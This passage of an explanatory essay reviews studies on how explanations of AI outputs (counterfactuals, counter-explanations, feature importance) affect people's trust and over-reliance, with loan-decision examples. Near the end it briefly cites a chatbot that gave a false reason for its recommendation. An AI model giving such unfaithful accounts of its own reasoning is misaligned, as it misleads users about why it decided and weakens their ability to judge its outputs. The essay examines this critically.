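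Each group had only about ten students, so the 9.1% was presumably a single student. Still, the difference between one in ten and seven or more in ten is hard to attribute to chance. No group judged the model without seeing rules or a summary, so it's unclear how much the misleading summaries raised trust and how much the honest ones lowered it. Telling students beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, didn't prevent the effect. When six other students could explore several explanations, including how the model treated different races and genders, only one trusted the model.

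### Do counterfactuals make people more sceptical?

Lee and Chew expected counterfactuals to reduce over-reliance on the AI by making people think about what would change its answer. In their study, seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. Participants first assessed the movement themselves, then saw the AI's score with an explanation and gave a final assessment.

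Each participant used two systems. One showed which features of the movement mattered most, and the other also gave counterfactuals describing how those features would have to change for the AI to give a different score. Participants assessed eight cases with each system. The AI had scored three of them correctly and five incorrectly. The table shows the change when the system included counterfactuals.

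| Change with counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer agreements with wrong outputs | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 (46%) |
| Fewer agreements with right outputs | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 (20%) |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 (21%) |

Lee and Chew describe the 21% as a reduction in over-reliance, but by their counts it is the net gain in correct decisions. People became more sceptical of all the AI's outputs, and more so of the wrong ones. By the first test, this is better than general distrust, especially for the laypeople. The therapists' agreement with the AI fell by similar proportions for wrong and right outputs, 31% and 29%.

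Other figures from the same study suggest a much smaller effect. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell between their first and final assessments by 18.0 points with feature importance alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals, on a measure that runs to 100. Therapists' accuracy fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. If counterfactuals had caused the whole difference in agreement, we would expect much larger gaps between the two conditions. Participants may have judged the cases in the counterfactual condition more accurately even before they saw the AI's output.

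The AI was right in only 37.5% of the cases, which also favoured anything that made people doubt it. Average trust was 73.8 out of 100 with feature importance and 45.2 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure better calibrated to that accuracy. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, a trust score of 45 would have been far too low, and people might have rejected a lot of good advice.

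The study also cannot separate the effect of counterfactuals from the effect of having more to read. The counterfactual system showed everything the other one did plus some text, and people took 18 seconds longer per case with it. They also found it less useful and more frustrating. An extra group given uninformative text of the same length would show whether the content mattered or people had just slowed down.

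An explanation that makes a model look worse can still be the more informative one. Carrie Cai's drawing experiment offers some indirect support for this. According to *EUCA* (2021), people thought the AI was more capable after seeing drawings similar to what they had meant to draw. Comparisons that resembled counterfactuals didn't always improve people's opinion of the AI, because they exposed its limitations.

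Newer studies don't settle the question. *Show Me How* (2025) paired counterfactuals with a chatbot to help non-experts use them. Novices who knew little about language models' weaknesses seemed inclined to rely too much on the chatbot, while better-informed users were more cautious. But the study didn't measure over-reliance directly.

The clearest reduction in over-reliance came from counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing them when people's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. They helped less when people saw them every time, and in one task people with high trust then did worse than with no counter-explanations. The researchers suggest that people stop reading them carefully. A bank could similarly show loan officers reasons to doubt the AI's recommendations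 only when the officers seem to be accepting all of them. But these results don't show that counterfactuals would have the same effect, because "with a debt of 10, the model would have approved" isn't an argument that the model is wrong.

### Is persuasion always a fault?

An explanation can persuade people by informing them. Suppose a loan officer wants to overrule a refusal because an old file gives the applicant's debt as 9. The explanation shows that the debt is now 15 and that the model would have approved the loan if the debt had been 10. The officer checks the new figure, finds it correct, and accepts the refusal.

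To judge the explanation, we need to know whether an equally polished one would have convinced the officer if the model had been wrong. It might not have, because the officer checked the debt and could have found an error. We can't tell from a single decision, so the first test compares many right and wrong outputs.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) distinguishes "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. A single counterfactual is always selective, so a bank's letter is closer to empowerment if it also lists the other facts the bank used and explains how to correct them.

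Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of only 0.19 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. This weak correlation isn't necessarily bad news, because a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust. An average across many systems therefore can't show whether people trusted the ones that deserved it.

Even a true explanation can persuade people of more than it supports. The exact figure in "with a debt of 10, the bank would have approved your loan" may make the bank's formula seem carefully designed, even if debt is a poor predictor of who repays. An applicant who takes the precision as a sign of quality may give up a reasonable complaint.

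False explanations can also convince people when nobody means to deceive them. One example is the chatbot that cited a television show's popularity when the real reason was its place on the list. Intent matters when a court or regulator decides whom to blame, but it doesn't change what the reader believes.

Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) warn in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that even the best current methods often produce wrong, misleading or incomplete explanations. They argue that a legal duty to explain could become a box-ticking exercise if the law sets no clear standards. Their argument is legal and technical, and they did not run an experiment on readers.
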